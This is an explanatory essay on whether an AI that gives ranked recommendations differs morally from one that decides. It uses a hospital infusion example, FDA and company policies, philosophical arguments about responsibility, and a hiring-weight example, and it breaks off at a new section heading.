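# Whether an AI that offers ranked recommendations differs morally from one that decides

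## Ranking, recommending and deciding

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems score and rank a set of options, then leave the final decision to a person. A hospital program may rank treatments for a doctor, a court's risk tool may score defendants by their chance of committing another crime, and a military program may rank possible targets for an officer. A ranked recommendation is a list of options, ordered by a system's score, from which a person chooses. A decision-support system gives its output to someone with the formal power to accept, change or reject it. An autonomous system, once activated, selects an option and carries it out without further human action. People disagree about whether this difference in who makes the final decision is also a moral difference.

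The dispute matters in practice because many rules permit AI to recommend where they forbid it to decide. The idea dates back at least to a 1979 IBM presentation. One of its slides, which the philosopher Trystan Goetze reproduces in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), states that a computer "must never make a management decision" because no one can ever hold it accountable. Companies that sell AI now write similar rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in effect since November 20, 2026, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in fields such as medicine, credit, housing, employment and migration. In national security work, OpenAI forbids the use of its tools for grave decisions, such as whether to use force, unless people exercise "appropriate human judgment" and remain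 accountable. These rules depend heavily on the person who reviews the AI's output, but there is no obvious minimum for what counts as "review" or "judgment".

### The steps of a decision

Making a decision involves several steps: gathering data about the case, generating options, scoring them, ranking them, cutting the list to a manageable length, displaying what remains, choosing, and carrying out the choice. A machine can take over some of these steps without the others.

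Suppose a patient needs a drug and three treatments are possible. The hospital's AI system reads the patient's record and scores them 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. Each score is the system's estimate of the probability that the treatment is the best of the three for this patient, so the scores add up to 1. An infusion pump that the system controls can deliver any of them. The hospital could arrange the last steps in four ways:

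- Version A shows the doctor all three treatments with their scores, and the doctor picks one.
- Version B shows only the first treatment, with a button to confirm it.
- Version C announces the first treatment and proceeds in 20 seconds unless the doctor stops it.
- Version D delivers the first treatment at once.

| Step | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data, generate options, score, order | System | System | System | System |
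| Cut the list | No cut | System, to one | System, to one | System, to one |
| Display | All three | First only | First only, with a countdown | Nothing beforehand |
| Choose | Doctor | Doctor confirms or declines | System, unless the doctor objects | System |
| Execute | Pump, on the doctor's choice | Pump, on confirmation | Pump, after 20 seconds | Pump, at once |

The system produces the same ordered list in every version. If the doctor always follows it, the patient also receives the same treatment, the one scored 0.62, so the results differ only when the doctor would have chosen something else. If the scores are accurate, the top treatment is best for about 62 of every 100 such patients, and version D gives the other 38 a worse treatment than they could have had. A doctor using version A can spare some of those 38 if she can identify them, but she may also overrule the system for some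 of the 62 it had right. Her presence improves the results only if her corrections outweigh her new mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, makes corrections rarer.

Engineers and lawyers often describe these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop". In versions A and B the doctor is in the loop, because nothing happens until she approves. In version C she is on the loop, because the system proceeds unless she stops it. In version D she is out of the loop. These terms describe what happens if she does nothing, not how much she knows or how long she has. A doctor who glances at version B for two seconds is still in the loop, though a version C with a 20-minute countdown might give her more time to think.

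Some writers classify a system by what the machine is connected to rather than by the person's role. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, did so at a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, in a panel that Woodcock summarizes in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. She defined a decision-making system as one that can connect data processing to the use of force, whether or not a human is in the loop. A decision-support system needs a human to turn its output into action. Version B is hard to classify by this test because the doctor must press a button, but the software is already connected to the pump that the button starts. If the button only added a note to the patient's chart for a nurse to act on, version B would clearly be decision support.

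Another speaker, Gregor Pavlin of the defense company Thales, separated software that describes a situation, for instance by detecting objects in satellite images, from software that suggests what to do. People later in the process can still catch an error in a description, but they have much less chance to do so when a machine selects actions. Klonowska also objected that debates about meaningful human control, which requires people to have real and informed influence and not just a formal power to approve, tend to treat control as either present or absent. People work with a system quite differently when they have five hours to decide than when they have one.

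### Where existing rules draw the line

US rules on medical software have put a boundary between versions A and B. Software for clinicians is not a medical device, and so falls outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four legal criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
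- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

In 2022 the FDA read the criterion on recommendations strictly. Software was a device if it gave a "single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options", wording quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Leaving the pump aside, version A could escape regulation and version B could not, although both used the same model and the same scores. *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports critics' objection that the rule made developers build artificial choice into their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course.

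The FDA partly relaxed its position in January 2026. It now intends not to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not change its reading of the statute. Version B would probably not benefit, because a treatment with a one-in-four chance of being the best choice is hard to dismiss as clinically inappropriate.

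The companies' policies put their main boundary later in the series of versions. Version D plainly breaks OpenAI's rule against automating medical actions without human review. Version C may break it too, depending on whether a chance to object within 20 seconds counts as review. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is more explicit. Its *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review a high-risk recommendation, with the authority to change it, before anyone uses it to implement a decision. This excludes both version C and version D.

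For physical actions, however, Anthropic accepts a human on the loop. The usage policy in effect since November 12, 2026 added controls for this kind of use, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on variables such as speed or dose must work independently of the model's output. The policy's list of physical actions includes giving a drug to a person. The same infusion can therefore require both a person's review beforehand, as a treatment recommendation, and a person who can interrupt it, as a physical action.

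Anthropic's policy also forbids customers to use its models to "make or suggest" decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, such as whom to arrest or release, so a ranked list for a human judge is no more acceptable there than an automatic ruling. Where the law allows it, however, a customer needs no human review before paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit in full. That exemption fits a concern with harm to the individual, but it would be hard to explain if a decision by a machine were wrong in itself.

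### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Much of the moral argument concerns who can be held responsible for the result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, distinguishes moral responsibility from causing something. If a fly gets in a scientist's eye and she stumbles, breaking a tube of poison that kills her colleagues, she causes their deaths but is not to blame for them. If she drops the tube on purpose, it is fitting to blame and punish her.

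On the usual account, which Goetze sets out on the Blog of the APA, a person must meet two conditions to be morally responsible for an outcome. She must have been in control of the actions that caused it (the control condition), and she must have been in a position to know what she was doing (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition). Ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who runs a red light is responsible even if she has never heard of the rule, because drivers ought to know it.

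Automation can undermine both conditions for responsibility. When a system acts without anyone's approval, no person controls the particular act. If the system learned its behavior from data, even its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. The machine cannot be blamed either, because it lacks the capacities of a moral agent. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article on learning machines, and Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that autonomous weapons would create such a gap.

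The gap, in which no one is to blame, differs from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but outsiders cannot work out their shares. The handbook chapter's example of the latter is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

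*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that lack of control does not by itself create a responsibility gap. A man who knows he has epilepsy drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for foreseeable kinds of accident. The argument also applies to version D. A hospital that installs it can see from the scores that about 38 in 100 patients will get a worse drug than they might have had, so it cannot plead ignorance when that happens. The argument works only for foreseeable harms, and the chapter concedes that a gap may remain for others.

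Responsibility may diminish in decision support as well as in autonomous systems, even though a person makes the final choice. The same chapter describes a soldier who sends a semiautomatic drone to find a terror suspect, reviews the result of its search and gives the order to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone has found the wrong man. The soldier made the final choice and bears some responsibility, but most people would probably hold him less responsible than if he had used a pistol, since the information he acted on came from the machine. This argument appeals to common intuition, which presumably depends on what the soldier could have checked.

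In the treatment example, the two conditions, knowledge and control, weaken at different points. From version A to B, the doctor keeps her veto but no longer sees that the system gave a rival treatment a one-in-four chance. From B to C, the display can stay the same, but her silence now counts as consent instead of refusal. From C to D, she loses all control over the individual case, and only those who chose to install the system still have a say. Someone who cares most about knowledge therefore has reason to draw the moral line earlier than someone who cares most about control.

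*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to the step from A to B. In it, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds in each to select an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI limited how many could be selected to six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the others, and also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to causing the crash. The researchers found no difference in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six selectable actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so the participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

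Participants given one option also made better decisions than the rest, because the AI's selection was correct in every emergency but the last. But the single option was more restrictive than version B. Participants could not save the drone by rejecting the option, whereas a doctor who declines in version B can still prescribe something else. Participants rejected all the actions in under 2 percent of cases. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. A designer could restore the feeling by adding a second option that no sensible person would pick, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

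Four views compete over where the moral line falls:

- The final human choice makes a difference in kind, which puts the line between approving an act and merely being able to interrupt it.
- A ranking can already be the decision, when the person who receives it does little more than pass it on.
- AI advice can leave responsibility worse placed than full automation does, because blame settles on a person who had little real influence.
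- The label "recommendation" or "decision" matters less than the conditions of control, such as the time, information and authority that the person has.

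## The case that the human's final choice makes a moral difference

On one view, an AI that ranks treatments differs in kind from an AI that gives them, and greater accuracy would not remove the difference. Ng Kwan Hoong, an emeritus professor of biomedical imaging at Universiti Malaya, gives a popular version of this view in *AI can recommend; humans must decide*, a 2026 letter to the Malaysian newspaper The Star. In Ng's example, an AI system has analyzed thousands of similar cases and recommends withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient. The doctors find the analysis statistically sound, but Ng thinks the decision still needs a person who is prepared to accept its consequences.

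Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five arguments that the person's final choice makes a moral difference. These arguments rest on different premises and fail in different circumstances.

### Only agents decide

The argument from agency holds that deciding means acting for reasons one understands, and that AI systems do not understand reasons, or at least not moral ones. If both premises are true, an AI that ranks drugs for a doctor provides evidence, as a laboratory result does, and the doctor is the first to make a decision about the patient. If the system delivers the drug by itself, the patient receives a treatment that nobody decided to give.

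Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, defends the second premise. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, for whom blaming someone means having attitudes such as resentment toward them. It can make sense to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you, because a cat has no grasp of moral reasons. Alrawashdeh argues that a computer might store the fact that torture is wrong but cannot fully understand it, because the computer has never felt pain. In her view, accusing a computer of wronging someone would be almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating a person's right to life.

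Alrawashdeh distinguishes original decisions, which require independent thinking, from derivative decisions, which apply an original decision that someone has already made. She would let computers make derivative decisions, provided that each one traces back to a person who is willing to take responsibility for it. In sport, the governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, which a referee then applies on the field. Her main example is a nurse who sorts emergency patients by the hospital's guidelines. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain, is rated low risk under the guidelines, and has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the responsibility lies with the people who wrote them, since the nurse applied them correctly.

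Her distinction makes the argument hard to use in defense of a final human choice. A hospital could adopt the rule "give each patient the treatment most likely to be best" and agree to answer for the results. The pump in version D, which delivers the top-ranked drug at once, would then make only derivative decisions, much like the nurse. Alrawashdeh's distinction therefore depends on whether a person made the original decision, not on whether the system recommends or acts. This raises the separate question of who sets the criteria of a ranking.

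A defender can reply that some choices about individuals do not involve applying an earlier rule. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on choices in which no option is best. Suppose someone must choose between a career in accounting, which pays more, and one in music, which offers more artistic pleasure. Perhaps neither is better overall. They are not equally good either, because if they were, a raise of $500 a year would make accounting better, and it need not. Chang describes such options as "on a par". More data cannot reveal the right answer, because there isn't one. The person has to commit to one of the values, and that commitment creates a new reason.

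Patients can face similar choices, such as between a drug that gives them more months to live and one that gives them fewer months with less pain. Scoring each drug by its chance of being "best" assumes that one of them is. If Kozlovski is right, choosing between them is an original decision each time, and a system that chose automatically would take that decision away from the people concerned.

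This reply applies only to hard choices, which probably don't include which antibiotic will kill a given infection. It also gives more reason to protect the patient's choice than the doctor's. A doctor who picks from the full list without asking what the patient values takes the commitment away from the patient, just as the pump does. A patient who had stated a preference in advance could leave the rest to a machine, whose decision would again be derivative.

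### A free choice breaks the causal chain

A second argument concerns who causes the result. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain how ordinary people, and judges who appeal to common sense, pick out one cause from the many conditions an event required. Under one of their principles, a later "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" breaks the causal connection between an earlier event and the harm if that person means to exploit the situation the earlier event created (quoted in Summers, *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, 2018).

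Lecture notes on the book, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, illustrate the principle with a forest fire. If someone starts a fire and a breeze spreads it, the breeze is a mere circumstance and does not break the chain of causation. The chain is broken if another person pours gasoline on the flames and the forest would not have burned otherwise. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reasoned similarly about a man who had supplied heroin to another adult. Because the user knew the facts and chose to inject himself, the court held that the supplier had not caused his death and quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction.

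This applies to AI only if a doctor who chooses from a ranked list makes a free and informed choice of this kind. If she does, her choice breaks the causal chain from the system and its makers to the result. In version D, nobody makes such a choice after the system produces its ranking, so the chain from the people who built and installed the system to the result is unbroken.

Hart and Honoré's principle describes how people talk about causes, but Summers points out that this does not show that judges ought to follow it. Critics also complained that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of ordinary language. Summers answers that later psychology experiments support their main principles, with some refinements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2005 entry *Causation in the Law*, Honoré gave a moral reason for the cutoff. Without it, he argued, a student's exam success would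 belong equally to the parents, teachers, doctor and everyone else who made it possible, and people would lose the sense that some successes and failures are distinctively their own.

Hart and Honoré's own exception for advice is a problem for this argument. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, even a fully voluntary act may not break the causal chain if an earlier person gave the later one a good reason to act, by bribing, persuading or advising. A recommendation is this kind of contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current *Causation in the Law*, which replaced Honoré's entry, lists further conditions from Anglo-American law for breaking the chain. The later person must have a motive that the earlier one did not supply, and must be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm or being reckless about it. A doctor who follows a mistaken ranking in good faith probably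 meets neither condition.

Honoré observes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people would naturally say someone who deceives or coerces another person causes what that person does. They would not naturally use the word "cause" for weaker kinds of influence, even if the law imposes responsibility for them. Advice seems to be one of these weaker kinds. On this more modest reading, the doctor who makes the final choice also answers for the result, but her choice does not release the people behind the system. Her responsibility also depends on how free she was. For Hart and Honoré, an act is not fully voluntary if the person lacked relevant knowledge, acted under duress or had no fair choice.

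### Advice leaves the weighing to the person

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz spent much of his career on the difference between advice and authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, explains that on Raz's account an authority's order is a "pre-emptive" reason. It replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, whereas an ordinary reason is weighed alongside them.

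In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens describes an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The soldier is not supposed to weigh the inconvenience to the motorist or the damage to the army's relations with the public, because that is the officer's job. Owens quotes Raz, who says that authority "removes the decision from one person to another".

The argument for a difference in kind rests on the premises that whoever weighs the reasons makes the decision, and that a recommendation is a reason for the doctor to weigh alongside what she knows about the patient. A system that only recommends therefore leaves the decision with her. In version D, the system's output leads to the infusion without any person weighing the reasons.

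Raz's own remarks on experts count against the second premise. In a passage that McMyler quotes, Raz wrote that a person benefits from expert advice only by letting it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. In the treatment example, the system scores three drugs at 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. Suppose the doctor knows nothing relevant that the system does not, but follows a hunch and gives the second drug instead of the first to 20 of every 100 patients. If the scores are accurate, she picks the best drug for about 55 of the 100, compared with 62 if she had always followed the system. The case for treating the system's advice as if it were an order therefore gets stronger as the system improves.

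McMyler replies that treating something as a pre-emptive reason does not give it authority. A person can copy a neighbor's gardening techniques without obeying the neighbor, who has not told anyone to do anything. Owens adds that a soldier who obeys a binding command can refer complaints to the officer, because responsibility has passed to the officer, while someone who does what a friend asks may share responsibility with the friend but cannot hand it over. Owens treats expert advice like a request, since an adviser does not bind anyone by declaration. A doctor who follows a ranking has likewise received no order, and she cannot refer complaints to the software. If the hospital ordered its staff to give the top-ranked drug, she would be under the hospital's authority, even with all three options on her screen.

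Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the idea that an AI's output should replace a person's reasons at all. Replacement is riskier with AI than with human experts, Lange argues, because AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt, and many return an answer without any reasons to put in place of the ones the user has given up. On Lange's alternative, the output is one contribution to the total evidence. The user defers by default but holds back in four situations:

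- The question falls outside the area in which developers have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

An allergy missing from the patient's record is an example of the last situation. This is a workable answer to Raz's point about experts, because the doctor in the calculation above had no such evidence and Lange would have told her to defer. But it also narrows what the argument can claim, since on most days the doctor's weighing would consist of checking for exceptions and then accepting the first item on the list.

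### People deserve someone who appreciates the stakes

The arguments so far concern the person who chooses. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues from what the person on the receiving end deserves. She relies on the idea of recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall described in 1977 as the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. Her premises are roughly these:

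- Doctors, judges and others with special duties toward a person must show recognition respect when they make a grave decision about that person.
- Showing it requires someone to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgment for this particular person, with an awareness of what it will mean for their life.
- An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability.

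It follows that a defendant who faces life in prison deserves a human decision even if a machine would reach the same one. The argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, so making them more accurate does not answer it. Susienka thinks that handing such decisions to machines also harms the people who do so. A judge who must apply a law to the person in the courtroom has to keep asking whether the law is a good one, and may stop asking once a machine applies it.

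Many patients would presumably give up some respect for a better chance of getting the right drug. If version D chose better than human doctors, a patient might even feel disrespected by a doctor who insisted on making the choice herself. Someone from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer a machine for similar reasons. Susienka accepts that AI could sometimes be the best option overall, and she does not want to stop people from having an AI judge if they want one. She replies that something of value is lost even when the exchange is worthwhile. That is plausible, but it makes the human decision one good among others, which a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh.

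Another objection is that high stakes cannot mark the boundary. Kozlovski notes that people already let AI systems drive cars and decide who is eligible for a loan. Susienka can answer the driving example, because her argument concerns relationships that carry duties of care, and a driver has no such relationship with a stranger on the road. Her complaint that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them is harder to defend, because doctors do the same whenever they rely on a drug trial. A better complaint would be that no one asks whether the statistics fit the particular patient.

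### What happens if nobody acts

A ranked list does nothing to a patient until someone acts on it. If the doctor falls asleep in version A, the patient receives no drug, whereas version D delivers one anyway. The argument from defaults combines this fact with the common moral premise that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. Unlike a recommender, an autonomous system may cause harm when people ignore it. An advantage of this argument is that it requires no claim about what machines can understand.

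The law gives the moral premise some support. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Anglo-American courts do not usually hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm, but the exceptions include people who have a special status or have undertaken to help. A hospital that has admitted a patient probably fits both exceptions. Hart and Honoré also called an omission a cause when it departs from what normally happens. One of their examples, which Summers repeats, is an accident caused by driving in the dark without lights. A patient who misses an urgent drug because nobody pressed a button can similarly complain that an omission caused harm.

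Doing nothing is therefore the safer default only in some cases. Suppose the doctor misses 10 of every 100 prompts. In version B, where she must confirm the top-ranked drug, those ten patients get nothing. In version C, where the pump starts after 20 seconds unless she objects, all ten get the top-ranked drug, which is the best one for about six of them. Version C does better if a second-best drug is still much better than none, but version B does better if the wrong drug could kill.

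A defender can make the weaker claim that some failures leave time for correction. A patient who has waited an hour for a drug can often still receive it, while nobody can take back a fatal dose. This is a good reason to require human approval before irreversible actions when delay does little harm. It does not establish a difference in kind, because the harm from delay is sometimes irreversible too.

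### Where the arguments draw the line

The arguments give different results when applied to the four versions of the treatment example. The table uses the strongest form of each argument, taking the replies into account.

| Argument | Version A (doctor picks from all three) | Version B (doctor confirms the first) | Version C (pump starts unless she objects) | Version D (pump starts at once) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
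| Agency | Doctor decides | Doctor decides | Doctor decides only if she lets the countdown run on purpose | Nobody decides about this patient |
| Intervening choice | Doctor shares responsibility for the result | Doubtful, because she does not see the alternatives | Doubtful for the same reason, with little time to find out more | No later choice |
| Advice | Doctor can weigh the ranking | Only if she has information of her own | Only if she can use that information within 20 seconds | Nobody weighs it |
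| Respect | Only if she endorses the choice for this patient | Same condition, harder to meet | Same condition, rarely met | Not met |
| Default | No action, no drug | No action, no drug | Drug flows without action | Drug flows without action |

Only the argument from defaults sharply separates version B from version C, which is also the line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The arguments from intervening choice and from advice start to become doubtful earlier, between A and B, because without the rival scores on her screen the doctor makes a less informed choice and has less to weigh.

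According to the argument from agency, some cases of version C involve a human decision and others don't. A doctor who reads the announcement, agrees with it and lets the countdown run has made a decision, just as if she had pressed a button, but if she missed the announcement, nobody has decided. Hart and Honoré's principle also covers deliberate omissions, so silence alone would not rule her out under that principle either. On Alrawashdeh's version of the agency argument, even D could be acceptable, provided that the hospital chose the rule and takes responsibility for each infusion.

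The argument from respect distinguishes between cases within version A. A doctor can look at all three drugs, pick the first and tell the patient what the computer recommended. Susienka holds that merely reporting a system's output does not meet the threshold of moral responsibility. She also doubts that the power to override a system is enough to protect people's dignity, partly because reviewers face pressure to conform. How often doctors, judges and soldiers depart from a recommendation is an empirical question.

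The arguments also differ in how much thought they require from the person. The argument from defaults requires none. A doctor who presses "confirm" all day without reading the screen satisfies it, because the pump still does nothing until she confirms. Doing nothing must amount to refusing; merely being able to refuse is not enough, since she can do that in version C too. The argument from agency requires slightly more, because she must act for a reason, but that reason can be that the system is usually right.

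The other arguments depend on conditions that giving someone a button to press cannot guarantee. An intervening choice has to be informed and reasonably free. A person weighing advice needs enough time and knowledge to notice an exception, even if Lange's checks stop well short of repeating the system's analysis. Respect requires something else, since a doctor could deliberate with great skill and still be indifferent to the patient.

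These differences matter when a hospital wants to save time by moving from version A to version B. Under the argument from defaults, the hospital has no reason to hesitate, because in both versions nothing reaches the patient without the doctor. Under the arguments from intervening choice and advice, it does have a reason, but it could resolve the concern by showing the doctor the other two scores. Susienka would still object, whatever the screen showed, if the hospital gave the doctor so many patients that she had no time to think about any of them.

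## The case that a ranking can already be the decision

Critics of the view that recommending differs in kind from deciding start earlier than its defenders, with the choices people make before a ranking reaches the doctor, judge or recruiter. People have to choose what the system predicts, how much each factor counts, which mistakes are worse and how many names stay on the list. If those choices settle most of the outcome, a person who accepts the top name may only be carrying out a decision that others have already made.

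### Value judgments inside a ranking

To rank job applicants, a company first has to define a good employee. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) considers a company that chooses "rarely late" as its test. Suppose that poorer people live further from work and get stuck in traffic more often, and that people with an immigrant background are poorer on average. The test then puts them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. A recruiter given the list sees who came first but not why lateness mattered so much.

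Predicting who will succeed is also a different task from deciding whom to choose. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tested whether language models separate the two. It asked them about the same matched candidates twice, once for a prediction and once for a decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the candidates equal verdicts both times, and declined to pick one when asked to decide. Treating candidates equally is defensible in a decision, but a forecast that they will do equally well is inaccurate if their prospects differ.

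*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) argues that even a system that only describes a case contains value judgments. One of its examples is a medical model that labels a mole "potentially cancerous" and leaves the treatment to the doctor. Someone has to choose the probability at which the label appears. Suppose doctors remove every mole with the label. Let p be the probability of cancer, M the harm of missing a cancer and U the harm of an unnecessary removal. Labeling the mole does less expected harm than leaving it unlabeled if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, that is, if p is above U / (U + M). If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary removal, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent. A mole with a 15 percent chance of being cancerous gets the label under the first judgment but not the second, although the medical evidence is the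 same.

Some choices remove people before scoring starts. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists filters for work authorization, location, salary and minimum credentials. It recommends that companies state these rules openly, along with who may override them, rather than hide them in a score. The form of a priority rule matters too. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examined weighted rules, which combine several factors, and hierarchical rules, which put some categories ahead of others. Both produced unequal outcomes across population groups.

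### Five candidates and two weightings

The hiring system in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) scores each candidate with a short formula:

S = β × T + (1 − β) × C − R

T is the candidate's technical fit, C is their fit with the company's culture, and R is a penalty for risks. All three lie between 0 and 1. The weight β sets how much technical fit counts relative to culture fit. The system sends the ten highest-scoring candidates to the next stage.

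Suppose five candidates apply for an engineering job and none has a risk penalty. Two managers could reasonably disagree about β. One might want 0.7 because the new engineer will mostly work alone on hard problems, while the other might prefer 0.4 because the last two engineers left after quarrels with their team.

| Candidate | Technical fit | Culture fit | Score at β = 0.7 | Place | Score at β = 0.4 | Place |
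|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.830 | 1st | 0.710 | 4th |
| Maria | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.820 | 2nd | 0.790 | 3rd |
| Nadia | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.780 | 3rd | 0.810 | 1st |
| Omar | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.725 | 4th | 0.800 | 2nd |
| Paul | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 5th | 0.600 | 5th |

A reviewer who always takes the first name hires Lee under one weighting and Nadia under the other. The candidates and the reviewer's behavior are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whoever set β. Maria would win if β were between one half and two thirds, and Omar would win if it were below one third.

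The person who set β decided that anyone with Lee's scores should come before anyone with Nadia's. It would be odd to say that they decided to hire Lee, whom they may never have heard of. In Alrawashdeh's terms, the decision about scores was the original one, and the reviewer who takes the first name makes only a derivative one.

How much the weights affect the result depends on the candidates. Paul cannot win under any weighting, because Maria, Nadia and Omar each beat him on both scores. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) ranked 30 universities on eight attributes with equal weights, then re-ranked them with two million random sets of weights. Only ten sets reproduced the full ranking, but the original top five stayed the top five in 69.3 percent of cases, and at least four of them stayed in the top five in 98 percent.

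In another test, Chen and Jagadish made small changes to the weights in a ranking of 500 universities. The top 100 stayed exactly the same in only 7 percent of cases, although on average about 98 of the original 100 remained in it. Someone looking for good universities could rely on such a list, but whether the one or two universities near the cutoff make the top 100 depends on the choice of weights.

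*School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments* (2026) suggests a way to tell which comparisons depend on the weights. It models schools that combine two test scores, as Japanese national universities commonly do, and gives each school a range of permitted weights. In one example, the order of two students reverses within that range, so a complaint that the school passed over the better student is justified at only some of the permitted weights. The same test works for the five engineers. If any β from 0.4 to 0.7 is acceptable, everyone else ranks above Paul, and Nadia ranks above Omar, across that range, but the order of the other five pairs depends on β.

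A system could show the reviewer this information. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes an interface that makes a recommendation only when the evidence separates the candidates well enough. Otherwise, the interface should ask for another fact, show a tie or leave the choice to the person. If the screen showed no clear winner among Lee, Maria, Nadia and Omar, the reviewer would have to make the value judgment herself.

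### Authorship

Somebody in the engineering example thought about β, but *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a company where nobody did anything comparable. The company buys a hiring system, trains it on its own past hiring records and sets it to predict which applicants will be "high performers". A recruiter reviews the resulting shortlist. She can override it at any time, and the company can always say who approved which candidate. But she is relying on a definition of merit that came from data she never examined, and nobody at the company has asked whether that definition suits this job.

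Walton argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers two problems. The first, which he calls an attributive gap, is the one Matthias and Sparrow described. In the second, an answerability gap, plenty of people are connected closely enough to the outcome to be held responsible, but none of them has made the value judgments on which the decision rests. The recruiter's company has an answerability gap. Giving her a better override button would not close it, because control over the system's output does not change where its criteria came from.

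His remedy is authorship, by which he means that people actually exercise judgment, and can answer for it, at five points:

- What the system is for.
- What standards its output must meet.
- How someone checks the output.
- Whether to accept it and act on it.
- Who stands behind the final result.

An institution can settle the first two in advance, but the other three come up again in every case. Walton's positive example is a doctor who uses AI to draft notes of her appointments. She has adopted her profession's standards for such notes. She corrects each draft against what happened at the appointment, and nothing enters the record until she signs it. The AI may write nearly every word without becoming the author in Walton's sense.

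Zeiser's account is less demanding. He imagines a recruiter, Susan, whose software ranks applicants without making clear how it weighs experience against education or diversity. If she follows the ranking without understanding the values behind it, the decision is less her own, even if she happens to share them. The decision would be more her own if she understood and endorsed those values, or adjusted the software to match hers. Walton replies that being able to endorse a value is not enough, because someone must at some point have faced the choice and made it.

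Walton's stricter standard is hard to accept where the criteria are uncontroversial. He describes software that sorts customer complaints by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. He thinks an operator who simply accepts this order has authored nothing. That may be true, but the customers don't seem to have lost much. Walton's objection is stronger in hiring, where people disagree about what a company should value.

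Zeiser's proposal to let users adjust the values has a practical weakness. If Susan can change β after seeing the names, she can pick the value that puts her favorite first. She would then really be making the decision, and the score would only disguise her preference. Asking her to set β before the applications arrive would avoid this.

These cases also don't show that the software made a decision, as the slogan "the system decides" suggests. In the engineers' case, the manager who chose the weight made the important value judgment, and at Walton's company nobody made it.

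### Relying on the system's view of the facts

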